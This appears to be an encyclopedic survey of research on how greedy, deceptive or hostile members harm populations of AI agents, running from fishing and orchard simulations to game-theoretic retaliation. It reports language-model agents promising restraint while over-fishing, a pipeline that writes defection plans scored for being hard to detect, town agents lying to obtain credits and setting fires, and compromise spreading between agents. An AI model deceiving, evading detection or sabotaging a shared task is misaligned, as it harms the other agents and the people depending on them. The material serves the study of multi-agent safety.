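# Robustness of populations of AI agents to disruptive or hostile members

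## Disruptive members and how robustness is measured

A population of AI agents is a set of agents that interact repeatedly in a shared environment, whether they work as a team or compete. Each agent's results depend partly on what the others do, so a few members can worsen the results of all. Researchers who study the robustness of such populations examine how much harm a few members can do, how they do it, and what limits it.

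*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a fishing village where five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, the catches become public, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. If each agent catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the village can continue indefinitely. If one agent instead catches 30 tons while the other four keep to 10, only 30 tons remain, and they grow to 60. The same catches would total 70 tons in the second month, so they would empty the lake and end fishing, even though four of the five agents never exceeded their share.

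When Piatti and colleagues added a profit-seeking newcomer to a settled group of four agents, the number of runs in which the common resource lasted all twelve months fell from eight of fifteen (53.3%) to five of fifteen (33.3%). *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also uses the lake scenario. Its agents write and vote on their own rules, and can fine or remove a member that over-fishes.

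### Agents, policies and rewards

In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations, such as "catch 10 tons if the lake is full". Its reward is a number that scores what happened, such as tons of fish landed. Members of a team usually share one reward, but in the lake each agent has its own, so one can gain while the rest lose.

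A reinforcement-learning agent starts with a more or less random policy and adjusts it over many trials towards whatever brought more reward. A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. In a September 2025 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison described such an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal, with the conversation so far as its short-term memory. These agents need not learn from reward while they work. Piatti and colleagues record each agent's catch as its reward, but the model itself stays the same, and only the text it is given changes, namely the other agents' messages and its notes on the previous month. A hostile member can therefore spoil a reinforcement-learning agent's training by changing which actions are rewarded, while a well-chosen sentence may be enough to mislead a language-model agent.

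Testing agents one at a time misses many of the failures that arise when they interact. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that agents serving their own users faithfully can still come into conflict when those users' interests diverge, and that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. They sort failures by the agents' goals: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Choosing a defence against a particular member also requires knowing what drives it.

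### Kinds of disruptive member

A disruptive member is any agent whose conduct lowers the results of the others, whatever the cause.

The mildest case is the faulty member, which follows the rules but makes mistakes, such as miscalculating or, if it runs on a language model, inventing a fact. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, regard such agents as only temporarily unreliable, because they can correct themselves after reading better answers. In one of their set-ups, this raised the weaker models' accuracy on mathematics problems from 25% to 38%. Checking and correcting a faulty member is therefore better than expelling it, because the group would lose an agent that might have recovered.

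A free-riding member takes the benefits and leaves the burden to others because it gains by doing so. The newcomer at the lake was a free-rider. Its instructions were to maximise its own profit and to be indifferent to the others' welfare, which is different from wanting to hurt them. Incentives can change how such a member behaves. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, designed a backup service whose members store copies of each other's files, for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory. Every student gains by storing less than a fair share, so the designers could not assume that free-riders would be rare. They made honest conduct more rewarding than cheating, so the service tolerates any number of members that act for gain. A member that fails to send an expected message loses service, and one that signs a promise to keep a file and later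 returns the wrong data has given the others proof of its misconduct.

Penalties don't change the behavior of a stubborn member, whose policy is fixed, but other members may be able to restrict its access to resources. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) placed a stubborn bot in an orchard game, where apples grow back only if the players leave some on the tree. The bot over-harvests throughout the game, whatever the other players do. When the players could communicate, the division of apples became slightly less equal, probably, the researchers suggest, because the players restricted the bot's access to the trees.

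A hostile member acts to harm the others or defeat their task, even at a loss to itself. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, observe that malicious players do not respond to rules or payments, which often leaves only the options of excluding them or limiting their number. A hostile member may also adapt and exploit the other members' reactions. If it can provoke two of them into fighting, it need not do much damage itself. Punishing it may then give it the reaction it wants, whereas disengaging (leaving, refusing further dealings or ignoring it) does not.

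A designer who calls a member "Byzantine" assumes that it may do anything, including the worst thing for the group, and may hide what it does, whatever its motive. The word comes from a problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease published in 1982, about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A defence that holds against Byzantine members also holds against faulty, stubborn and hostile ones, provided there are few enough of them. Aiyer and colleagues allow at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members in a group of n, or three in a group of eleven. Usage varies. Lee and colleagues count honest but mistaken agents as Byzantine, while Moscibroda and colleagues keep the word for malicious players.

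Finally, a converted member is one that was honest until it copied a bad member. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the standard Byzantine model assumes a fixed, known number of bad members, while compromise among language-model agents can spread. In the group of eleven, which can tolerate three bad members, one looks harmless, but if another member converts each day, the guarantee fails on the third day. How fast the behavior spreads therefore matters more here than how severe it is. Removing the first bad member does nothing about the agents that have already copied it, and reputation is a poor guide to finding them because they have clean records from before they converted.

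A defender inside the group can see how another member behaves but has to guess which of these causes is behind it. A confused model and a saboteur can send the same wrong answer, and Lee and colleagues assume that the reliable agents cannot tell them apart. If the defender guesses wrong, it may act against an ally that made an error or keep listening to an enemy.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

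Game theorists study the same difficulty in a much smaller setting, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other. Each cell below gives player A's points first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the repeated version, the same pair plays many rounds, and each player can base its next move on the other's earlier moves. The best-known such policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move.

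A single round cannot distinguish a free-rider from a hostile player, because defecting both raises a player's own score and lowers the other's, but ten rounds against tit-for-tat can. A player that always cooperates earns 30 points, and so does its partner. A player that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while its partner earns 9. A free-rider that looks ahead therefore has good reason to cooperate for most of the game. A player that keeps defecting gives up 16 points and lowers its partner's score by 21, which suggests either hostility or a stubborn policy that cannot change. The basic game also requires both players to move in every round, so they can disengage only in versions that add an option to leave.

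### Measuring the damage

The simplest way to measure robustness is to plot a population's loss in performance against its share of disruptive members. An experimenter runs the population with no disruptive members, then with 10%, 20% and so on, and records the group's result each time. If W(0) is the result without disruptive members and W(x) is the result with a share x, the loss is 1 − W(x)/W(0). In a robust population, the loss stays low as x grows.

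The curve depends on whose results go into W. In the lake example, an agent that catches 30 tons raises the first month's total from 50 to 70, so the disruption looks like a success when judged by that month's total catch. Moscibroda and colleagues count only the costs of the non-malicious players, since a malicious player could otherwise make the figure much worse just by raising its own costs.

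Their own measure, the price of malice, starts from a population of selfish players in equilibrium, where no player can lower its expected cost by changing only its own choice. It uses the ratio of the social cost in the worst equilibrium to the best achievable social cost. The price of malice for b malicious players is this ratio with those players present, divided by the ratio with none present. A value of 2 means, roughly, that the malicious players have doubled the cost of a system whose players were already selfish.

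Moscibroda and colleagues analysed the effect of malicious members in a game about computer viruses. Each computer on a grid either pays 1 for protection or risks a loss L. A virus then starts at a random computer and infects every unprotected one it can reach. The malicious computers pretend to have protection. Suppose there are 10,000 computers in 100 columns of 100, L is 100, and every second column has protection. This is an equilibrium because an unprotected computer's expected loss is exactly 1, the price of protection. The total cost is 10,000. If one computer in each of ten consecutive protected columns is malicious, eleven unprotected columns join into one region. The virus is about eleven times as likely to hit this region as a single column, and it does eleven times the damage there. Although only one computer in a thousand is malicious, the total cost rises to about 21,100, because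 the honest computers relied on protection that the malicious ones did not have.

The result changes if the selfish players know how many liars there are, but not where, and each prepares for its own worst case. They then buy more protection, which also shields their neighbours. Moscibroda and colleagues argue that the price of malice can then fall below 1, meaning that fear of an enemy leaves the group better off. They call the inverse of this ratio the "Fear Factor". Their theorem caps the benefit at a factor of about 27 but does not show that a gain near that size occurs.

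The price of malice can also be low because a group already does badly without a disruptive member. In the tests by Piatti and colleagues, groups running on the smallest models exhausted the resource in the first month even without a greedy newcomer. A report of relative loss should therefore include the absolute result.

The tolerance threshold is the number or share of disruptive members beyond which the group fails, so it depends on how failure is defined. Moscibroda and colleagues also asked how many malicious players could stop the virus game from ever settling by switching their announced choice back and forth. Two can always do so, and one can on some networks, though not on a network where every computer connects to every other. If failure means never settling, the game tolerates at most one malicious player, even when the rise in cost is modest. Lee and colleagues instead defined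 their limit as the number of bad neighbours that any one agent may have, so a large population can contain many bad members if they are far enough apart.

Robustness is how little a group's results fall while disruptive members are present, while resilience is how far and how fast those results recover once the disruption ends. None of these figures measures that recovery. Suppose a hostile member is active in two populations from round 3 to round 6 and then leaves. The table gives each group's result per round.

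| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–2, before | 100 | 100 |
| Rounds 3–6, hostile member active | 80 | 40 |
| Rounds 7–10, after it has gone | 80 | 100 |

Population A is more robust during the attack, keeping 80% of its normal result while B keeps 40%. But A never recovers, perhaps because its members have stopped trusting each other, while B returns to normal as soon as the attack ends. Over ten rounds, A collects 840 and B collects 760. If play continues, B's total matches A's in round 14 and exceeds it from then on.

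Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, roughly define robustness as the reward a team can expect while a disturbance lasts, and resilience as the reward it can expect from the disturbed state onward, with no further disturbance. In 82,620 experiments on tasks such as controlling drones and traffic lights, they found that tuning a team for better cooperation also improved both quantities under mild disturbance, but that the link weakened as the disturbance grew. Robustness to one disturbance also did not carry over to another. For example, teams that coped with noise in every member's actions could fail when a single member's observations were wrong. In the tests that corrupted one member's actions, the bad policy had a weight of only 20%, so these tests represent a partly compromised member more than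 a fully hostile one.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine decline and recovery into a single score, where 1 means that the group did as well as an undisturbed baseline. They compute it for the apples available, the surviving trees, the equality of shares and the time between harvests, then take the harmonic mean of the four, so one very poor result pulls the whole score down. Human groups scored higher than groups of GPT-4 agents, whose scores fell sharply as the researchers removed more apples, especially when the agents could not communicate. A weakness of this comparison is that all groups share one baseline, so a group that is better at tending an orchard gets a higher resilience score even if it recovers no faster. And because the over-harvesting bot never leaves, the score measures recovery from lost apples with a disruptive member still present, not recovery after the bot is removed.

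## What a few uncooperative members do to a shared resource

A minority can destroy a renewing resource even if nobody copies it and nobody strikes back. The lake game from *Cooperate or Collapse* is simple enough to show why. Let S be the stock in tons at the start of a month and H the total catch. The next month then starts with

S_next = min(100, 2 × (S − H))

unless fewer than 5 tons are left, which ends the game. A group that catches the same H every month can keep going only while S is at least 2H, so five members who take 10 tons each need a full lake and have no margin.

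Now suppose that one member takes 11 tons instead of 10 and the other four never change their catch.

| Month | Stock at start | Catch | Left in the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 2 | 98 | 51 | 47 |
| 3 | 94 | 51 | 43 |
| 4 | 86 | 51 | 35 |
| 5 | 70 | 51 | 19 |
| 6 | 38 | 38 | 0 |

By the start of the sixth month, the greedy member has taken a total of 5 tons more than its share, but the lake is 62 tons short. The other 57 tons are fish that never hatched, because the missing fish left no offspring. A greedier member mostly makes the lake empty sooner. Taking an extra 5 tons a month empties it in month four, and taking an extra 20 tons a month empties it in month two.

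The group can protect itself by leaving some slack. If the four ordinary members take 9 tons each, the fifth can take 14 without doing any harm. The four can also respond to overfishing by reducing their own catch. If one member insists on 30 tons, the others have to cut back to 5 tons each, and the lake then lasts indefinitely. This group would score perfectly on a robustness measure based only on the stock, although the greedy member earns six times as much as anyone else. The resource survived a third of the runs in which Piatti and colleagues added their greedy newcomer, so at least one member presumably held back in those runs.

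### Greed, threats and panic

Piatti and colleagues tested one kind of newcomer. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used the same simulation to compare six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, most of them familiar from game theory:

- greedy exploitation, or taking more than a fair share
- strategic deception, or promising restraint while planning to over-fish
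- threat, or demanding a large catch and threatening to empty the lake if anyone objects
- punishment, or harming rule-breakers even at a cost to oneself
- first-mover advantage, or grabbing so much early on that the others must accept what remains
- panic buying, or over-fishing for fear that others will do it first

One agent in each group of four was uncooperative and followed a plan that a separate language model prepared in four stages. A generator wrote five plans, with a message and a catch size for every one of the twelve rounds. A verifier removed plans that broke the game's rules or did not fit the intended behaviour. A scorer rated the rest for fit, profit, persuasiveness and how hard they would be to detect, and kept the best. After each round, a refiner adjusted the plan for the remaining rounds based on what the other agents had said and done.

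On a composite score of the group's health, where an undisturbed group gets 100, a single unselected plan lowered the score to about 51, and the full procedure lowered it to about 16. An experiment that merely tells an agent to be selfish may therefore understate the harm a capable agent could do.

Overall, cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds without over-fishing, while groups with an uncooperative member collapsed within 1 to 7 rounds. The figures for individual models fit this pattern less closely. In the table, over-use is the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable amount, and the last two columns show averages over the six behaviours.

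| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Over-use, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77% |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80% |

Without an uncooperative member, only groups running on the two GPT models lasted all 12 rounds in every run. Mistral-7B's groups ruined the lake in the first round with or without one. Groups running on GPT-5-mini or Mistral-Large still lasted all 12 rounds in a fifth of the runs with an uncooperative member.

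A figure above 25% in the over-use column means that the other three agents were over-fishing too, because one agent in four makes only a quarter of the catches. GPT-5-mini's groups stay below 25%, but the Llama groups exceed it. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B already over-fished in about a third of their catches when everyone was supposed to cooperate. The ordinary members of the Llama groups may have done this without copying anyone, because the sustainable catch shrinks with the stock, and a member that keeps taking its usual 10 tons eventually takes too much.

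Greedy and first-mover agents emptied the lake fastest, while deceivers took longer. The greedy agents evidently did not need secrecy to do damage, because their instructions told them to be openly selfish. The other members could see the problem, but they could respond only by talking and fishing. Punishers did the least damage, since they over-fish only after somebody else has broken the limit. In one of the generated plans, however, once anyone has taken more than 8 units, the punisher permanently switches to taking 40 every round. Because it cannot fine the offender alone, its punishment harms the whole group.

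### The last apple on the tree

The orchard experiments of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine an agent that over-harvests throughout with sudden losses of apples. The nine scenarios vary how often the losses occur (one, two or three times per episode) and how severe they are. At each loss, each apple on a tree with more than one left has a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing, depending on the scenario.

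For each indicator, such as the number of apples, their resilience score treats the decline, from the first loss to the worst point, separately from the recovery, which runs from there to the end. Suppose an episode lasts 250 steps, the loss comes at step 100 and the worst point at step 150. If the group averages 60% of the baseline during the decline and 80% during the recovery, its score for that indicator is (100 × 1 + 50 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.8) / 250 = 0.84. (The published formula has integrals in place of these averages, but an undisturbed group would then not score 1.)

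The human groups outscored the GPT-4 groups and did well in all nine scenarios, whether or not they could talk. Communication helped the GPT-4 agents more than the humans, but not enough when losses were both frequent and severe. The most likely reason for the gap is that the humans tended to leave the last apple on a tree, whereas the GPT-4 agents tended to eat it. The GPT-4 groups stripped the orchard so consistently that the researchers ran their longer test, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, only on humans. About 60% of the trees survived that test, with the over-harvesting bot present throughout.

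So the same disruptive member was tolerable in one population and not in the other. It is unclear how much the bot contributed to the GPT-4 groups' failure, because every scenario included it and the agents might have stripped the trees without it. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

Training can produce some of the restraint that the humans showed. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random around a single apple tree and ranked the episodes by resilience. They then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to the better-ranked episodes, and trained new agents on this reward combined with each agent's own harvest. The new agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of test episodes, less often than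 agents trained by the standard methods, and they also harvested more. In a larger orchard with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for their own apples. The resilience score improved less clearly and was not significantly higher than that of QMIX, a common method for training teams.

Each test episode in the small orchard contained three disruptions: a loss of apples, a period of slower regrowth, and a period when one agent lost control and moved at random. The random movement lasted 150 of 5,000 steps, and the results combine its effect with those of the other two disruptions. It also represents a faulty member rather than a greedy one. The method seems to make members more careful with the tree, but both agents had learned the same reward, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of an outsider with different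 aims.

### When the shared resource is time

A few members can also waste a group's time. In *Exploring the Effects of Subversive Agents on Consensus-Seeking Processes*, Vorster and Leenen simulate a project team in which each member's view on a topic is a number. Members discuss topics in pairs, after which either both settle on a middle position or one adopts the other's view. A phase of the project ends only when everyone agrees on every topic. Subversive members try to delay this by holding views far from the group's average, but they stay within two standard deviations of it to avoid suspicion and move closer to it as the group converges.

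In a team of twenty, with the subversive members at 1.8 standard deviations, one subversive delays agreement by 16%, two by 46%, three by 127% and four by 385%, so four cause about 24 times as much delay as one. Ordinary meetings draw views together while subversives push them apart, and as the two effects approach balance, the time to agreement grows without limit. At two standard deviations, four members out of twenty can stall the project forever, which is the basis for Vorster and Leenen's figure of 20%.

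That figure is not a general threshold. In teams of 100, the share of subversives needed to delay a project more than twentyfold was 16% when they stood at 1.8 standard deviations and 34% when they stood at 1.4. When a tenth of the members were subversive, again at 1.8 standard deviations, the delay grew with team size, from 27% in a team of ten to 67% in a team of forty. Coordination did not noticeably change the delay, but it helped the subversives steer the final decision.

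Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether a few steadfast members can keep a group of five language-model agents cooperating. Every pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the whole cycle then repeated. In some groups, two of the five had instructions to be "resilient cooperators", which forgive occasional defections and punish them only briefly and mildly, if at all. The other three were copies of the same model with no special instructions.

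The effect of the two steadfast members on the ordinary ones depended on the type of model. When the steadfast members were present, ordinary members cooperated about 9 percentage points more often among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but about 10 points less often among models trained mainly to follow instructions. In every model, the steadfast members themselves cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups of only steadfast members. All five models were small. No group contained a deliberately hostile agent, so the experiment does not show whether steadfast members can contain an attacker.

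### Ten agents in a town

The lake, the orchard and the project team each have one resource and a few possible moves. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less constrained experiment by the company Emergence AI. The researchers ran five copies of a simulated town for fifteen days, each with ten agents and the same jobs, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

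The agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which they earn when their neighbours vote to reward their work. They can also steal credits, punch each other or set fire to buildings, all of which are crimes under the town's rules. A fire closes a building for four hours. Some actions are possible only in certain places, so an agent who sets fire to the library, for example, stops the whole town from doing research during that time.

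Angelo (2026) reports a total of 180 crimes for the Grok town in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, and Riethmüller reports 683 for the Gemini town in *Research simulation*. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Survivors out of ten | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (within four days) | 180 |
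| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

The number of survivors is a poor measure of hostility here. Every agent survived in the town with the most crime. In the GPT-5-mini town, the agents rarely attacked each other but also failed to organise anything, and they all died.

The crime count, which covers punches, thefts and fires, also misses free-riding on other members' generosity. Claude's agents committed no crimes, but they told the most verified lies. In 18 cases an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none left, while the records showed that it had unspent ones. Many of these cases were the same story sent to several neighbours.

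The instructions also encouraged conflict to some extent. They listed punching as a way to regain influence, though they added that violence was criminal, and they told the "conflict mediator" agent to manufacture conflict. But Claude's agents had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between the towns.

The mixed town comes closest to having a few bad members among many. Two of its three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Flora set the most fires, either 28 or 56 (the paper gives both numbers). Seven of the town's ten agents died.

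A single run cannot show that Flora and Mira destroyed the town, because that would take repeated runs with those two replaced. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time, but their figures come from one run per town. A gap as wide as 0 to 683 crimes is hard to attribute to chance, but one run shows only that an outcome is possible, not how often a mixed town would lose seven members. The ten agents in a town also react to each other constantly, so each town counts as one observation rather than ten. The researchers' suggestion that agents pick up their neighbours' norms has the same problem, because the mixed town had only two or three agents per model, each with a different job.

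### If the group could exclude someone

In most of these experiments, members cannot expel one another. Suppose that the four ordinary members at the lake can expel the greedy one and then go on taking 10 tons each. Their total catch is 40 tons, so they need a stock of at least 80 to sustain it. If the offender was taking 11 tons, they have until the start of the fourth month, when the stock is 86. A month later it is 70, and the stock collapses even without the offender. If the offender was taking 30 tons, the stock is down to 60 after a single month, which is already too low. Expelling the offender then helps only if the others also cut back. At 5 tons each, they can bring the stock back to 100 in two months.

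The collapse times Kulshreshtha and colleagues report therefore apply to groups that could neither expel a member nor cap its catch. The four subversives who stall a team of twenty depend even more on the rules, because they need permanent membership and a requirement that everyone agree. If 80% agreement were enough, they would lose their veto, though they could still slow the others down. In the groups Jung and colleagues studied, partners were anonymous, so an agent could not recognise a past defector and refuse to play with it. The orchard may be a partial exception, because the researchers suspect that the players kept the bot away from some of the trees.

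Agents in the towns could vote to remove a member. A proposal needed the support of 70% of all agents, or seven in a town of ten, so any four could block it by not voting. Agents in the mixed town cast more votes than those in any other town, but only around 55% of their votes were in favour.

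## How one hostile act becomes a cycle of retaliation

Members that cannot expel an offender can still retaliate against it. At the lake, this hurt everyone because members could retaliate only by fishing more. In a contest between two individuals, a retaliator can hurt the offender alone. The threat of retaliation deters many attacks, but when members do retaliate, a single attack or mistake can start a feud.

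### Why populations contain retaliators

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price asked why animals with dangerous weapons so rarely use them on their own species. In many snake species, for example, rival males wrestle but do not bite. The usual explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could also benefit the individual.

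In their computer model, two animals take turns to move. Each can use a harmless conventional tactic, use a dangerous one, or retreat, which hands the other the win. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which must then retreat. Winning is worth 60 points and a serious injury costs 100. A dangerous move that causes no serious injury costs its target 2 points, and an animal that escapes serious injury gets up to 20 points for a short contest. The model has five strategies:

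- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as the opponent does.
- Hawk uses dangerous tactics until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks an opponent that has not attacked, turns harmless when the opponent hits back, and retreats when hit a second time.
- Retaliator uses conventional tactics but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that 5% of the time it tries an unprovoked attack. It keeps attacking if the opponent does not hit back, and otherwise stops.

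Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. Each row of the table shows the average points that the five strategies earn against one kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
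| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

A strategy is evolutionarily stable, roughly, if no other strategy does better once almost everyone has adopted it. In a population of Mice, nearly every opponent is a Mouse, so only the first row matters. Hawks and Bullies can invade because they earn 80 there, while Mice earn 29. Hawks are not stable either, because when two of them meet, one is always seriously injured, and a Mouse that runs away does much better. In a population of Bullies, Hawks and both kinds of retaliator do better than Bullies. Only Retaliator is stable, since no strategy earns more than 29 in its row.

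In a population of Retaliators, a Mouse does as well as a Retaliator because the two behave identically until somebody attacks. Mice can therefore become more common by chance, and unprovoked attacks then become advantageous. With 7% Mice and 93% Retaliators, a Prober-Retaliator averages 0.07 × 56.7 + 0.93 × 26.9, or about 29, the same as a Retaliator. Above 7% Mice, it does better than a Retaliator and becomes the most common type.

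Retaliators keep Hawks rare, but a Retaliator that meets a Hawk loses 22.3 points on average, whereas a Mouse gains 19.5 by leaving at once. Against a Bully, the Retaliator does better, gaining 57.1 points to the Mouse's 19.5. So hitting back works better than leaving if the attacker will back down, but much worse if the attacker is stubborn or truly hostile and keeps fighting.

The result also depends on how much damage one attack can do. If the chance of serious injury per dangerous move is 90% instead of 10%, Hawk becomes a stable strategy, because whoever strikes first usually wins. Agents that can disable one another with a single action are closer to the 90% case.

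### Why a cooperative strategy must be provocable

The political scientist Robert Axelrod reached a similar conclusion from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. His book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes two tournaments in which computer programs played the game against each other. Tit-for-tat won the first, against 13 other entries and a program that moved at random. It also won the second, which had 62 entries, although all the entrants knew the results of the first.

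The eight best programs in Axelrod's first tournament were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few moves. But Axelrod also proved that a nice strategy can resist invasion only if it is provocable, meaning that any defection has some chance of bringing a defection in return, whether immediately or later. If a nice strategy never reacted to a defection in round 50, a newcomer that defected only in that round would gain 2 points and lose nothing afterwards.

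The second tournament showed that a program can be too slow to retaliate. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it finished 24th because some contestants had written programs to exploit leniency. One of these, TESTER, defects in the first round to check whether its opponent retaliates. If the opponent does, TESTER cooperates as an apology and plays tit-for-tat from then on. If not, it soon settles into defecting every other round. Tit-for-two-tats never faces two defections in a row, so it never retaliates, and it averages 1.5 points a round while TESTER averages 4. TESTER lowered its victims' scores but finished only 46th itself.

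Axelrod writes that he began the project believing that one should be slow to anger. He says the value of a quick response was one of his biggest surprises.

### One mistake between two retaliators

Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
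| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

In round 3, B punishes A's mistake. In round 4, A punishes B in return, and they continue to take turns retaliating. Each player now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and nothing in either strategy will end the exchange. Two automated editors would be in the same loop if each restored its own version of a page whenever the other changed it.

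Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may make things worse. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect from then on and get 1 point each per round.

It is possible to work out how much time the pair spends in each condition. Let every move have the same small chance *e* of coming out wrong, and ignore the rare rounds in which both players err. The pair then moves between three conditions:

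- From mutual cooperation, a mistake by either player starts the alternation, with a chance of 2*e* per round.
- From the alternation, one mistake restores cooperation and the other leads to mutual defection, with a chance of *e* each.
- From mutual defection, a mistake by either player brings back the alternation, with a chance of 2*e*.

In the long run, the pair must enter each condition as often as it leaves it. If *c*, *a* and *d* are the shares of time spent in mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection, then 2*e* × *c* = *e* × *a* and 2*e* × *d* = *e* × *a*. So *c* and *d* are each half of *a*, and because the three shares sum to 1, *c* = *d* = 1/4 and *a* = 1/2. During alternation, A defects alone as often as B does. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, and a player's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

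The result does not depend on the error rate *e*, so players who make fewer errors end up with the same average but take longer to reach it. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the pair makes a mistake about once every 50 rounds, so a short game may avoid most of the damage.

Deliberate defections have the same effect. A program called JOSS played tit-for-tat in Axelrod's first tournament, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat itself, JOSS made its first unprovoked defection in round 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. JOSS made its second in round 25, and both programs defected from then until the game ended at round 200. JOSS scored 241 points and tit-for-tat scored 236, while steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

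When Axelrod reran the tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread the other's move, tit-for-tat got into long feuds, though a second misreading often ended them. It still came first because many of the other programs were less forgiving and coped even worse.

### Forgiveness and contrition

A player can dampen a feud without giving up retaliation. Axelrod suggests returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". Generous tit-for-tat works this way. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with some probability *q*. Each retaliation then happens with probability 1 − *q*, and the feud ends the first time a player doesn't retaliate. A single mistake leads on average to (1 − *q*) / *q* further defections, which is nine if *q* is one tenth and two if *q* is one third.

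More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but too much of it makes defection profitable. Suppose that the other player defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which leaves the offender with 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3 × (1 − *q*). The defection is not worthwhile as long as

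3 × (1 − *q*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≤ 1/3

Defecting in every round would average 5*q* + (1 − *q*) points, which exceeds 3 only if *q* is above one half, so the lower limit of one third applies. If two players forgive at this rate and one move in a hundred goes wrong, each averages about 2.97 points, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat.

The other remedy is contrition, in which the player that made the mistake accepts its punishment. Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of which player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. In the example above, A would treat B's defection in round 3 as deserved, and both would cooperate again in round 4.

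This works only if the two players agree about what happened. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found in *The logic of contrition* that the strategy recovers from mistaken actions much better than tit-for-tat when both players use it, but is vulnerable to mistaken perceptions. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B retaliates and believes it is justified. A knows that it did nothing wrong, so it retaliates too, and each now believes that the other wronged it.

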